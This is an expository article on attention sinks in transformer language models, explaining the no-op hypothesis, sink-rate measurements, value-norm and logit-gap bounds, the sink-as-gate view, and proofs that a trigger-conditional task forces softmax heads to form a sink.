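# The no-op hypothesis: attention sinks as a way for softmax heads to do nothing

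## What softmax attention does, what a sink is, and where the no-op idea came from

Transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all large language models, use attention to move information from one token of a text to another. An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention from most other tokens although its content is not relevant to them. In language models the sink is usually the first token, often a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) marker with no meaning of its own. The no-op hypothesis, named after the programming term for an instruction that does nothing, is one of the earliest explanations of sinks and probably the most influential. It proposes that attending to the sink is how an attention head, one of the many small units that work in parallel inside the network, does nothing at positions where its function does not apply.

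### How a head computes its output

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each. The vector starts as an encoding of the token, and every layer adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Because layers add to the stream instead of overwriting it, a component can leave the vector at a position unchanged by outputting zero there, which is called a no-op.

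Each layer contains a feed-forward network, which works on every position separately, and a set of attention heads, which carry information between positions. Even small models have many heads. BERT-base and GPT-2 small each have 144, in 12 layers of 12. In most descriptions of the architecture, a layer stacks its heads' results and multiplies the stack by one big matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as each head independently adding its own contribution to the residual stream, so it makes sense to ask whether a single head contributed anything at a single position.

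Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. Roughly, the query at position $i$ encodes what would be relevant there, the key of token $j$ encodes what kind of thing token $j$ is, and the value vector of token $j$ is what it contributes if position $i$ attends to it. The match between query and key gives the attention logit

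$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The softmax function turns the logits into attention weights, and the weights combine the value vectors into the head output:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j .$$

A final matrix $W_O$ maps $o_i$ back to the width of the residual stream, and the head adds the result to the stream. In models that generate text from left to right, a causal mask sets the logits of all later tokens to minus infinity, so position $i$ can attend only to positions 1 to $i$, and the first position can attend only to itself. BERT, which is trained to fill in masked-out words, has no causal mask, so every token can attend to every other.

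Exponentials are positive, and the denominator makes each row of weights sum to one. Because of this normalization, the head outputs a weighted average of value vectors. The weights depend only on differences between logits. If a head scores three tokens at −5 each, each gets a weight of one third, as it would if all three scored +5. A head therefore can't indicate that no token matches by giving them all low scores.

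A head cannot shrink the value vector $v_j$ for one query and keep it large for another, because $v_j$ depends only on token $j$. Spreading the weights evenly so that the value vectors cancel might work on a long and varied text, but the result would depend on which tokens the text contained, and with only two tokens there would be little to cancel.

### Sinks, and how to count them

Xiao, Tian and colleagues named attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), after running into them while trying to make models process very long texts with limited memory. When Meta's Llama-2-13B kept only the most recent 1,024 tokens of a 65,000-token book in memory, its perplexity was 5,158 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better). Keeping the book's first four tokens along with the latest 1,020 reduced perplexity to 5.40.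 Replacing those four tokens with line breaks raised it only to 5.60. The model evidently depended on having tokens at the start of the text, almost regardless of what they were.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, that a token is a sink only if it gets high attention despite having little useful content. In left-to-right language models, the first token fits this description best, though delimiters and words with little meaning sometimes do too. In BERT, the sinks are [SEP] (a marker that closes each stretch of text), [CLS] (a marker at the very start) and, to some extent, full stops and commas. In transformers that process images, they are patches of plain background.

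Xiao and colleagues argue that sinks form on the first token because, under a causal mask, it is the only token that every position can see, so training can rely on it. An experiment in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) is consistent with this. When a model was trained with a prefix of five tokens, the sink appeared among the prefix tokens rather than on the first token alone. BERT also fits this explanation, since visibility favors no position there and the sinks fall on markers that are present in every input. But sinks on the first token are hard to remove. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), a report on a recent attention design, describes adding a dedicated learnable sink like the one in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. It took over most of the sink-like attention in some heads, but in others the first token remained the sink, so the final design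 omits the learnable sink.

Eyeballing attention maps does not scale to models with hundreds of heads, so Gu and colleagues proposed a measure that has since become common. For head $h$ in layer $l$ and a text of $T$ tokens, take the average weight that token $k$ receives from itself and all later positions:

$$\alpha_k^{l,h} = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T} A_{ik}^{l,h}.$$

The sink rate is the share of heads, over all $L$ layers of $H$ heads each, for which this average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

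$$\mathrm{Sink}_k^{\epsilon} = \frac{\text{number of heads } (l,h) \text{ with } \alpha_k^{l,h} > \epsilon}{L \times H}.$$

They use $k=1$, $\epsilon = 0.3$ and $T=64$, and acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the threshold. A head that spread its weight evenly over all visible tokens would give the first token an average weight of about 0.07 in a 64-token text. The rate tends to fall as texts get longer, so figures are comparable only at the same $T$. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) applies a measure of the same form, also with a threshold of 0.3, to Mamba. Mamba is a sequence model without softmax attention, but one can extract something like attention weights from its computation.

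Gu and colleagues measured the rate on ordinary text, on randomly drawn tokens, and on a single token repeated 64 times:

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

The zeros occur because positions in Llama and Mistral affect attention only through the distance between tokens. Gu and colleagues prove that identical tokens then have identical hidden states, so no position stands out and the attention disperses. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each absolute position, which is presumably why its first token still stands out.

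In the column for random tokens, the rate fell in all four models. On a simple reading of the no-op idea, it should have risen, because nonsense should give heads less to do. I would not put much weight on this either way, because the rate only shows whether a head's average exceeds 0.3, and random text may trigger some heads by accident.

The sink rate also depends only on attention weights, not value vectors, so a high rate alone cannot show that a head is doing nothing.

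Other ways of counting give similar results. *From Attention to Activation* reports that Llama models attend most strongly to the first token in 98% of their heads. The exceptions are mostly in the lowest layers. Xiao and colleagues found that the lowest two layers of Llama-2-7B attend mostly to recent tokens and that the sink dominates above them. *What Makes Position Zero Special* (2026) reports that the sink in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B begins after layer 7. The sink develops during training. In a model of about 60 million parameters that Gu and colleagues trained, it appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000.

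### From null attention to the no-op

The no-op idea is four years older than the term "sink". In April 2019, *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (Vig, 2019) presented a tool for drawing attention maps and reported that many heads in GPT-2 sent all their attention to the first token. Vig interpreted this as a "null pattern" that appears when the linguistic property a head responds to is missing from the input, and suggested that models might benefit from a dedicated null position. Two months later, *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) measured the pattern in GPT-2 small on Wikipedia sentences. On average, 57% of the attention went to the first token, and in some heads more than 97% did. Vig and Belinkov called this null attention and filtered it out before studying the rest.

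In *What Does BERT Look At*, from the same month, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) tested the interpretation, which Vig and Belinkov had not done. They ran BERT-base on 1,000 random Wikipedia segments of at most 128 tokens. Each segment had two consecutive paragraphs, with [CLS] at the start and a [SEP] after each paragraph. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to [SEP], compared with about 1/64 if attention were spread evenly over 128 tokens. A second version of BERT, trained on lowercased text, showed a similar pattern, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

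At [SEP] positions, heads put more than 90% of their attention on that [SEP] and the other one. Clark and colleagues reasoned that [SEP] would have to attend broadly over the segment if it collected information for other heads to read. This is a good argument against the idea that heavy attention to [SEP] is useful because [SEP] summarizes the text. It does not exclude the possibility that [SEP] holds a fixed vector, the same for every text, that heads add wherever they attend to it.

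Clark and colleagues' positive evidence starts with heads whose function is known. Head 8-10 (layer 8, head 10) links direct objects to their verbs. On newspaper text with hand-annotated grammar, it attends most to the right verb for 86.8% of direct objects, against 40.0% for the best rule that always picks a word at a fixed distance. Words that are not nouns have no verb to find, and in this head they mostly attend to [SEP]. This is what one would expect if attending to [SEP] were a way for the head to do nothing, but they based the observation on example attention maps and did not count how often it holds.

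The other piece of evidence comes from gradients, which measure how strongly BERT's training loss would respond to a small change in each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the gradients for [SEP] become very small. This means that attending a little more or less to [SEP] makes almost no difference to what BERT predicts.

It helps to see what this gradient consists of. From the formula for the head output,

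$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{ij}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial o_i} \cdot v_j ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The product is small if the value vector of [SEP] is short. It is also small if that vector is long but points in a direction to which the loss happens to be insensitive at that point. So the result supports the no-op reading without establishing a near-zero value, and Clark and colleagues were careful to present the no-op as speculation.

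The gradient also treats each weight as if it could change alone, which softmax does not allow, so the result is compatible with the severe failure that Xiao and colleagues saw in Llama-2-13B. Deleting the sink tokens removes both their value vectors and the largest term in the softmax denominator. The weights on all remaining tokens then grow, and heads that had been writing almost nothing start writing averages of the remaining value vectors.

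Three works in 2023 developed this speculation into an explanation based on how softmax works. In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) wanted to store a model's internal numbers in fewer bits, but a few enormous values made this difficult. They traced these outliers to heads that leave the residual stream unchanged by putting their weight on uninformative tokens with small value vectors. They credited Clark and colleagues with the no-op interpretation and added that the outliers grow because softmax weights can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps pushing the logits further apart. Xiao and colleagues attributed the first-token sink to the same constraint, since a head must still put its weight somewhere when no token matches. Evan Miller's blog post *Attention Is Off By One* proposed adding one to the denominator of softmax so that the weights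 could sum to less than one. Xiao and colleagues note that this is equivalent to giving every head an extra token whose key and value are all zeros.

### The hypothesis and its four claims

Softmax forces a head's attention weights to sum to one even at positions where no visible token is relevant to the head's function. According to the no-op hypothesis, training therefore leads the head to put nearly all of its weight at those positions on a token whose value vector is close to zero, so its output leaves the residual stream almost unchanged.

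That sentence bundles four claims, and any one of them could fail while the others hold.

1. The constraint binds. There are positions at which the model does better if a given head writes nothing, and the sum-to-one rule is what stands in the way. If heads always had something useful to write, the rule would cost nothing and would explain nothing.
2. The sink's value vector is near zero. This is a matter of measurement, head by head. A sink with an ordinary-sized value vector would add the same vector at every position that attends to it, and that is not a no-op. Why training should shrink these vectors is a further question, which Su and colleagues list as unresolved.
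3. Heads switch by input. The same head rests on the sink at some positions and attends to content at others, as head 8-10 seems to. A head that sat on the sink for every input would be dead weight, and its sink would be no evidence of a switch.
4. Removing the constraint removes the sink. A model trained with attention weights that need not sum to one, or with some other way to silence a head, should have no use for a sink and should not form one. If it forms one anyway, something besides normalization is producing it.

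## How attending to a near-zero value switches a head off

A head with nothing useful to add at position $i$ should produce an output $o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ close to the zero vector. Since the weights sum to one, this can happen only if all the value vectors in view are short, they cancel one another, or one token with a very short value vector takes almost all the weight.

### Why short values and cancellation are costly

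Making every value vector short would work only for a head that never has to write anything, because a token's value vector is the same for every position that attends to it. For example, one BERT head links direct objects to their verbs. If a verb's value vector were short enough for an adverb to attend to it harmlessly, the verb's direct object would get almost nothing from it either.

A position could instead attend to itself and keep its own value vector short, but a later position may need to copy from it. Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) analyze this option together with cancellation in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*. They consider a head that must output exactly zero at some positions and copy an earlier token at others, and they assume the BOS token's value is zero. They prove that, under two geometric conditions,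 the head can output zero only by putting all its weight on BOS.

The part about cancellation is easy to reconstruct. Suppose that all the other value vectors lie on one side of some plane through the origin, so that a direction $u$ exists with $u \cdot v_j > 0$ for every $j$. Then

$$u \cdot \sum_j A_{ij} v_j = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(u \cdot v_j) > 0,$$

and no choice of softmax weights over these tokens can produce zero. Linearly independent value vectors rule out cancellation too, since only weights of zero would make them sum to zero. Súkeník and colleagues checked the geometry in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B. In the middle layers, every token vector they sampled pointed away from the BOS vector (negative cosine similarity), which puts all of them on one side of a plane. The matrix that turns them into values also had full rank, so the values inherit the property.

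The theorem concerns an output of exactly zero, while a real head only needs a short output vector. But approximate cancellation doesn't look promising either. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) reports an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 between the value vectors of ordinary tokens in Llama-3.1-8B. If every pair had a cosine of 0.2 and all the vectors had the same length, an even average of 100 of them would be 46% as long as a single vector, and an average of a million would be 45% as long. If their directions were unrelated, the average of 100 would be 10% as long. Uneven weights could make the average shorter, but the head would need different weights for every text, and it would have to set them using logits that each depend on only one query and one key.

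A null token avoids all this. Its value vector can always stay short because no position needs to copy anything from it, and it can be the same token in every text. Sending attention there also incurs little weight decay, the usual penalty on large parameters. Súkeník and colleagues compare a sink with diagonal attention, in which each token attends to itself, for $T+1$ tokens with mutually orthogonal vectors. The combined query-key matrix that sends every token to the sink has one nonzero singular value, of size $\kappa\sqrt{T+1}$, where $\kappa$ sets how sharp the attention is. Sending every token to itself takes $T+1$ singular values of size $\kappa$. Weight decay in effect penalizes the sum of the singular values, which for $T = 100$ is about $10\kappa$ for the sink and $101\kappa$ for the diagonal pattern.

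By one count, 6% of heads in GPT-2 medium, 0.6% in Llama 3.1 8B and 9.5% in Gemma 7B keep at least 40% of their attention on the diagonal, where each token attends to itself. A head that attends only on the diagonal moves no information between positions, but it still writes something based on each token's own value, so it isn't a no-op unless that value is near zero.

### How short the sink's value vector has to be

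If a head puts nearly all its weight on one token and still writes almost nothing, that token's value vector must be short. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, turn this into a bound. Let the sink $s$ receive a weight of at least $1-\varepsilon$, let the output have length at most $\delta$, and let $V_{\max}$ be the length of the longest value vector. Split the output into the sink's part and a remainder $r_i$ from all the other tokens:

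$$o_i = A_{is} v_s + r_i .$$

The other tokens share a weight of at most $\varepsilon$, so $\|r_i\| \le \varepsilon V_{\max}$. Therefore

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\|v_s\| \;\le\; \|A_{is} v_s\| \;=\; \|o_i - r_i\| \;\le\; \delta + \varepsilon V_{\max},$$

and dividing by $1-\varepsilon$ gives

$$\|v_s\| \;\le\; \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V_{\max}}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $V_{\max} = 10$, the bound is $0.2/0.99$, or about 0.2, so the sink's value vector can be at most about 2% as long as the longest one. Half of the bound comes from $\delta$, the output the head may still write, and the other half from $\varepsilon V_{\max}$, because the sink's value could cancel the other tokens' contribution $r_i$. To cancel it exactly, the sink's value would have to equal $-r_i/A_{is}$ at every position that attends to the sink, which is possible for one fixed vector only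 if that ratio is the same at all of them.

The lengths in this formula are measured after applying the output matrix $W_O$, because a long value vector adds almost nothing to the head's output if $W_O$ maps it to nearly zero.

The bound weakens quickly as the sink's attention weight falls. With the same $\delta$ and $V_{\max}$, a sink weight of 0.9 allows a value of length up to 1.2, and a weight of 0.8 allows up to 2.6. Below a weight of about one half, the bound exceeds $V_{\max}$ and excludes nothing. Gu and colleagues' sink rate uses a threshold of 0.3, so it can include heads that the bound doesn't constrain.

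The argument also assumes that the head's output is short, so it can't show that this is true of any particular head in a real model. However, in a toy head that Fesser and colleagues trained to output nothing on some inputs, the sink's value vector did end up about 125 times shorter than ordinary value vectors.

### How far the sink has to outscore the other tokens

A short value vector is no use unless the sink also wins the softmax. Suppose that $m$ other tokens all have the same attention logit and the sink's logit is higher by a gap $g$. The sink's weight is then

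$$a = \frac{e^{g}}{e^{g} + m},$$

and setting this equal to $1-\varepsilon$ gives

$$g = \ln\frac{m(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For 100 competitors and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the gap is $\ln 9{,}900 \approx 9.2$. For 10,000 competitors it is 13.8. The gap grows with the logarithm of the number of competitors, so multiplying that number by 100 adds only 4.6.

A nearly identical formula applies when the competitors' logits differ. A lemma in *Sessa* (2026), a paper on a related sequence architecture, shows that the sink gets a weight of at least $1-\varepsilon$ whenever its logit exceeds the largest of the $m$ competing logits by at least $\ln(m/\varepsilon)$. For 100 competitors and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that margin is 9.21.

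The same formula helps explain why sink rates tend to fall as texts get longer. If all the other tokens have equal attention scores, the sink's score must exceed theirs by 3.3 to get a weight of 0.3 at the end of a 64-token text, and by 7.4 at the end of a 4,000-token text.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that the spread of a head's logits (the largest minus the smallest) can't exceed a limit set by the size of the query and key matrices and the length of the vectors they multiply. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, they measured an average spread across heads of 5.7 in Google's Gemma 2B and 5.8 in Gemma 7B, with maxima of 14.8 and 32.7.

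For a file of that length, a sink must score 12.9 above its competitors to get a weight of 0.99, assuming the competitors all score equally. A head whose scores span only 5.7 can put at most about 7% of its weight on any one token, even if all the others have the lowest score. So only the heads with the largest spreads could switch off almost completely by attending to a single token. These measurements don't identify the top-scoring token, and a head may attend to several tokens at once, so they limit how much weight one sink can take but not how idle a head can be.

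Fesser and colleagues use a simple construction to show two ways the model can widen the gap. It can strengthen the query-key matrix along the direction that marks positions where the head should do nothing, or lengthen the sink's vector along that direction. Both raise the sink's logit in the same way.

Neither ever brings the other weights to exactly zero, which would take an infinite gap. *Softpick* (Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji, 2025) counted exact zeros in the attention weights of softmax models and found only those caused by numerical underflow, where a number is too small for the computer to represent. Each tenfold reduction in $\varepsilon$ adds about 2.3 to the gap, however small $\varepsilon$ already is, which is why Bondarenko and colleagues attributed the growth of activation outliers to this mechanism.

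### The sink as a gate

So far the head has been either working or closed. Most of the interest lies in between, and a small rearrangement of the output makes that range visible. Write $a = A_{is}$ for the sink's weight at position $i$, and rescale the other weights so that they sum to one:

$$\tilde A_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{1-a}\quad (j \neq s), \qquad \bar v_i = \sum_{j\neq s} \tilde A_{ij}\, v_j .$$

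The vector $\bar v_i$ is the average over the other tokens, and the output becomes

$$o_i = (1-a)\,\bar v_i + a\, v_s .$$

This is exact for any token $s$, sink or not. The rescaled weights $\tilde A_{ij}$ are the ones the head would have produced without the sink, because softmax divides every exponential by the same denominator and the sink only enlarges that denominator. So the sink changes how much the head writes but not the proportions in which it mixes the other tokens.

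If the sink is a null token, the last term is negligible and

$$o_i \approx (1-a)\,\bar v_i .$$

The factor $1-a$ is a number between zero and one that multiplies the head's output, in other words a gate. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, carry the algebra one step further. Let $D = \sum_{j \neq s} e^{s_{ij}}$ be the sum of exponentials over the other tokens. Then

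$$1-a = \frac{D}{D + e^{s_{is}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,s_{is} - \ln D}} = \sigma\big(\ln D - s_{is}\big),$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid function, the S-shaped curve that many networks use for explicit gates. The quantity $\ln D$, the log-sum-exp of the other logits, behaves like a soft maximum. If one logit stands far above the rest, $\ln D$ is close to that logit. If $m$ logits are equal, it is their common value plus $\ln m$, which brings back the gap formula from above.

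The gate is half open when the log-sum-exp of the other tokens' logits, $\ln D$, equals the sink's logit, $s_{is}$. It can close because no visible token matches the query, which lowers $\ln D$, or because the query points strongly towards the sink's key, which raises $s_{is}$. Both can happen with an ordinary sink token. The dedicated sink in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models has one learned logit per head that is the same for every query, so that gate varies only with how well the other tokens match the query.

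The gate formula is exact for a GPT-OSS-style sink because the sink has no value vector. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, calls such an entry a phantom key and contrasts it with a learned sink token, whose own value partly leaks into every output that attends to it. Wang also proves a more general version of the rearrangement. If each value vector $v_j$ carries a multiplier $g_j$, the output equals a rescaled average times a single factor $\sum_j A_{ij} g_j$. Setting the multiplier to zero for the sink and one for everything else gives $1-a$ again.

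Several tokens can act as sinks at once, in which case $a$ is the sum of their weights. Fu and colleagues note that this happens in DeepSeek-V4, where the first token still draws substantial attention even though the model has a learned sink. Estimating the gate from only one of these tokens would overstate how open the head is.

The gate scales the whole average by one factor, so it can't help a head choose between tokens. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report results consistent with this limit. They trained a small model to find the relevant document among up to 10,000 in its context. As the collection grew, the relevant document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01, while the output's norm barely changed. Adding a sink term that took account of length hardly helped. Multiplying the logits by a factor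 that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents worked much better, presumably because it sharpens the competition among the documents.

### A half-open head

Consider a head that sees 100 irrelevant tokens with a logit of 0 and a null sink with a logit of 9.2, so that the gate is 1% open. Now add one more token whose value vector has length 10, and let its match with the query improve:

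| Logit of the added token | Weight on the sink | Gate ($1-a$) | Length it contributes | The same without a sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 6.0 |
| 7 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 9.2 |
| 9.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 9.9 |
| 11.4 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 9.0 | 10.0 |

Without the sink, a token with a logit of 7 contributes almost as much as one with a logit of 11.4, since both logits are far above those of the irrelevant tokens. With the sink, the second contributes nine times as much as the first, because the strength of the output now depends on how the matching token's logit compares with the sink's. A head that could only be fully on or fully off could not vary its output in this way. In Fesser and colleagues' toy task, sinks also formed when the target was a weakened output rather than zero.

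A head can also open partly when it should stay shut. Suppose the added token is removed from the same example and the number of irrelevant tokens grows from 100 to 10,000. The sink's logit is still 9.2 above theirs, but their combined weight rises from 1% to 50%. The head is then half open even though no token is relevant, and it writes half the average of the irrelevant value vectors. For the head to stay shut on longer texts, the sink's logit must rise or the irrelevant logits must fall.

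Evidence from a trained model suggests that the gate scales a head's output in proportion to $1-a$. For each head of Llama-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone plotted the length of the non-sink part of the output, $(1-a)\,\bar v_i$, against the sink's weight $a$. The length fell roughly linearly as $a$ rose, and in most layers a straight line explained more than 70% of the variance for the median head. The fit could have been poor, because the length of $\bar v_i$ could have varied a great deal between positions.

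They also found that the first token's average weight in this model was 0.708, which makes the average gate about 0.29. That average would be the same whether heads were 29% open at every position or fully open at 29% of positions and closed at the rest.

Their results also show that the first token's value vector, besides being short, points slightly against the others, with a cosine of about −0.2. A small amount of it cancels part of what the other vectors add to the output, so the output is shortest at a sink weight somewhat below one.

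Suppose the average over the other tokens, $\bar v_i$, has length 1, the sink's value vector has length 0.2, and the cosine between them is −0.2. The output is shortest at a sink weight of 0.93, where its length is 0.185, compared with 0.2 at a weight of 1. The effect is small here, but it grows if $\bar v_i$ is shorter. Cunningham and Muça Cirone conclude that sinks actively suppress information, whereas most earlier work treats them as passive. The disagreement is about whether the term $a\,v_s$ in the output is small enough to ignore.

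Setting the sink's value vector to zero tests that directly. Cunningham and Muça Cirone scaled it down in layers 2 to 30 of the Llama model, and perplexity rose steadily as the value approached zero. When Fu and colleagues zeroed the first token's value in every head, the average score on nine benchmarks fell from 70.4 to 64.1 in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and from 66.9 to 65.9 in Qwen3-14B. They call the loss negligible, which is hard to accept for Qwen3-8B, whose score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, dropped from 75 to 50.

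Zeroing the value only in heads whose average sink weight exceeded 0.75 didn't lower the average score in either model. The gate formula therefore seems safe for heads that attend strongly to the sink. In heads that attend less to the first token, that token's value vector may carry something the model uses. That could also explain why perplexity rose in the Llama experiment, which didn't separate heads by how strongly they attend to the sink.

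## A proof that some tasks force softmax attention to form a sink

A head can switch itself off by attending to a null token, and *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that one artificial task requires a sink. Every one-layer softmax model that performs the task accurately enough has one, however it was trained. So for this task, sinks can't be explained as a solution that gradient descent happens to reach when equally good solutions without a sink exist. The task imitates heads that researchers have observed in Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B, which write something when a particular kind of input appears and otherwise attend to the first token.

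### The trigger-conditional task

Each input is a sequence of $T$ tokens, and each token is a vector of $n$ numbers, with $T \ge 4$ and $n \ge 5$. Three of the numbers are flags that mark, respectively, BOS, a single trigger token, and all the remaining tokens. The other $n-3$ numbers are the token's content. They are all zero for BOS, and for the other tokens they are drawn independently from one continuous distribution with a bounded density. The trigger is equally likely to be at any position $\tau$ from 2 to $T$.

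At the trigger, the model must output the mean of all tokens from position 2 up to and including the trigger. At every other position it must output the zero vector:

$$y_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{\tau-1}\displaystyle\sum_{k=2}^{\tau} x_k & \text{if } i = \tau, \\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } i \neq \tau. \end{cases}$$

The smallest case that the theorems cover for softmax has four tokens of five numbers each, for example:

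| Position | Token | Flags (BOS, trigger, other) | Content | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BOS, $b$ | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | zero |
| 2 | ordinary token, $z$ | 0, 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.2 | zero |
| 3 | trigger, $t$ | 0, 1, 0 | 0.4, 0 | (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.45, 0.1) |
| 4 | ordinary token | 0, 0, 1 | −0.3, 0.9 | zero |

Ran-Milo measures a model $f$ by its worst error at any position of any possible sequence:

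$$\eta = \sup_{x}\, \max_{i}\, \| f(x)_i - y_i \| .$$

This is much stricter than an ordinary training loss, which averages over examples, because a model that gets even one sequence in a million badly wrong has a large $\eta$.

The one-layer model is a single head with no residual connection and no feed-forward network. Its output is $f(x)_i = \sum_{k \le i} A_{ik} V x_k$, where $V = W_O W_V$ combines the value and output matrices.

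### The three theorems

For one layer of softmax attention, choose any tolerance $\varepsilon$ and any failure share $\delta$, however small. Ran-Milo proves that there is a threshold $\eta_0 > 0$ such that every model with $\eta \le \eta_0$ satisfies

$$A_{i1} \ge 1 - \varepsilon \quad \text{at every position } i \neq \tau$$

on at least a share $1-\delta$ of sequences. The threshold depends on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$, the sequence length, the number of coordinates and the content distribution. A softmax head can get as close to zero error on this task as one likes but never reach it, because its weight on BOS never reaches exactly one.

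The second theorem concerns a stack of $L$ softmax layers. If the error is small enough, then for at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the sequences whose trigger comes at position 3 or later, some layer $\ell$ has a position $i$, other than BOS and the trigger, that puts attention weight $A^{(\ell)}_{i1} \ge 1-\varepsilon$ on BOS.

For the third, Ran-Milo replaces softmax with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero, leaves positive ones unchanged and does not normalize them to sum to one. A one-layer model of this kind can solve the task with $\eta = 0$ and $A_{i1} = 0$ at every position.

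### Why the head cannot rest on a content token

Ran-Milo proves the first theorem by contradiction. The first three tokens of the table are enough to follow the argument, because the causal mask hides the fourth token from them. Suppose that a model has an error of only $\eta = 0.001$, but that position 2 gives $z$ a weight of 0.5 instead of putting its weight on BOS.

Position 1 can attend only to itself, so its output is $Vb$. The target there is zero, so $\|Vb\| \le 0.001$. At position 2 the output is $0.5\,Vb + 0.5\,Vz$, and the target is again zero. Hence $\|0.5\,Vz\| \le 0.002$ and $\|Vz\| \le 0.004$, which means $V$ maps $z$ almost to zero.

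This does no harm at position 2, but the trigger at position 3 has to average $z$ with itself, and it has to use the same $V$. Take a second ordinary token $z'$ that differs from $z$ only in its first content number, which is −0.5 instead of 0.5, and suppose that the model crushes $z'$ as well. The correct outputs at the trigger are then

$$\tfrac12(z+t) = (0,\,0.5,\,0.5,\,0.45,\,0.1), \qquad \tfrac12(z'+t) = (0,\,0.5,\,0.5,\,-0.05,\,0.1),$$

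which point about 36 degrees apart. What the head actually outputs at the trigger is

$$A_{31}Vb + A_{32}Vz + A_{33}Vt ,$$

or the same with $z'$. The first two terms have a combined length of at most 0.005. The rest is a multiple of $Vt$, which is the same vector in both sequences, so only the multiplier can differ. No line through the origin passes within 0.24 of both correct outputs. In at least one of the two sequences the error is therefore more than 200 times the 0.001 that the model was supposed to have.

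The full proof must show that such a pair of tokens exists. If the head fails to rest on BOS in a fixed share of sequences, then the tokens it crushes form a set of probability $p > 0$. Because the density is at most $M$, this set cannot be arbitrarily thin, so for any content coordinate it contains two tokens that differ by at least $p/(2M)$ in that coordinate and agree in all the others. For example, if content is uniform between −1 and 1, then $M = 1/2$, and a set of probability 0.1 contains two tokens at least 0.1 apart.

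The argument would fail if $Vt$ pointed along the coordinate in which $z$ and $z'$ differ, because the head could then produce the right difference just by changing the weight on the trigger. With at least two content coordinates, $Vt$ can't line up with both, so Ran-Milo makes $z$ and $z'$ differ in the one $Vt$ is less aligned with. This is why the theorem requires $n \ge 5$, which leaves room for three flags and at least two content numbers.

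The proof reduces longer sequences to short ones, because removing a token from a softmax only raises the weights of the remaining tokens. If position $i$ gives $z$ a weight of $\gamma$ in a long sequence, the same query gives $z$ a weight of at least $\gamma$ in the sequence of BOS, $z$ and $x_i$. The bound from the short sequence then carries over in the slightly weaker form $\|Vz\| \le 4\eta/\gamma$.

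Positions after the trigger need an extra step, since the head might attend to the trigger token there instead of BOS. When the trigger is at position 2, the correct output is the trigger token itself, with its flag of one, which implies $\|Vt\| \ge 1-2\eta$. A later position can therefore give the trigger a weight of at most $4\eta/(1-2\eta)$, or about 4% for an error of $\eta = 0.01$. Any other weight not on BOS would have to be on ordinary tokens. Ran-Milo rules this out by moving the trigger to the end of the sequence, so that the position in question comes before the trigger.

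### A shorter argument with a stronger conclusion

Súkeník and colleagues derive a stronger form of the first theorem from their own result on heads that must output exactly zero. In their version, once $\eta$ is small enough, $A_{i1} \ge 1 - C\eta$ at every non-trigger position of every sequence, with no exceptional share $\delta$. The constant $C$ depends only on $n$ and the content distribution, not on the length of the sequence.

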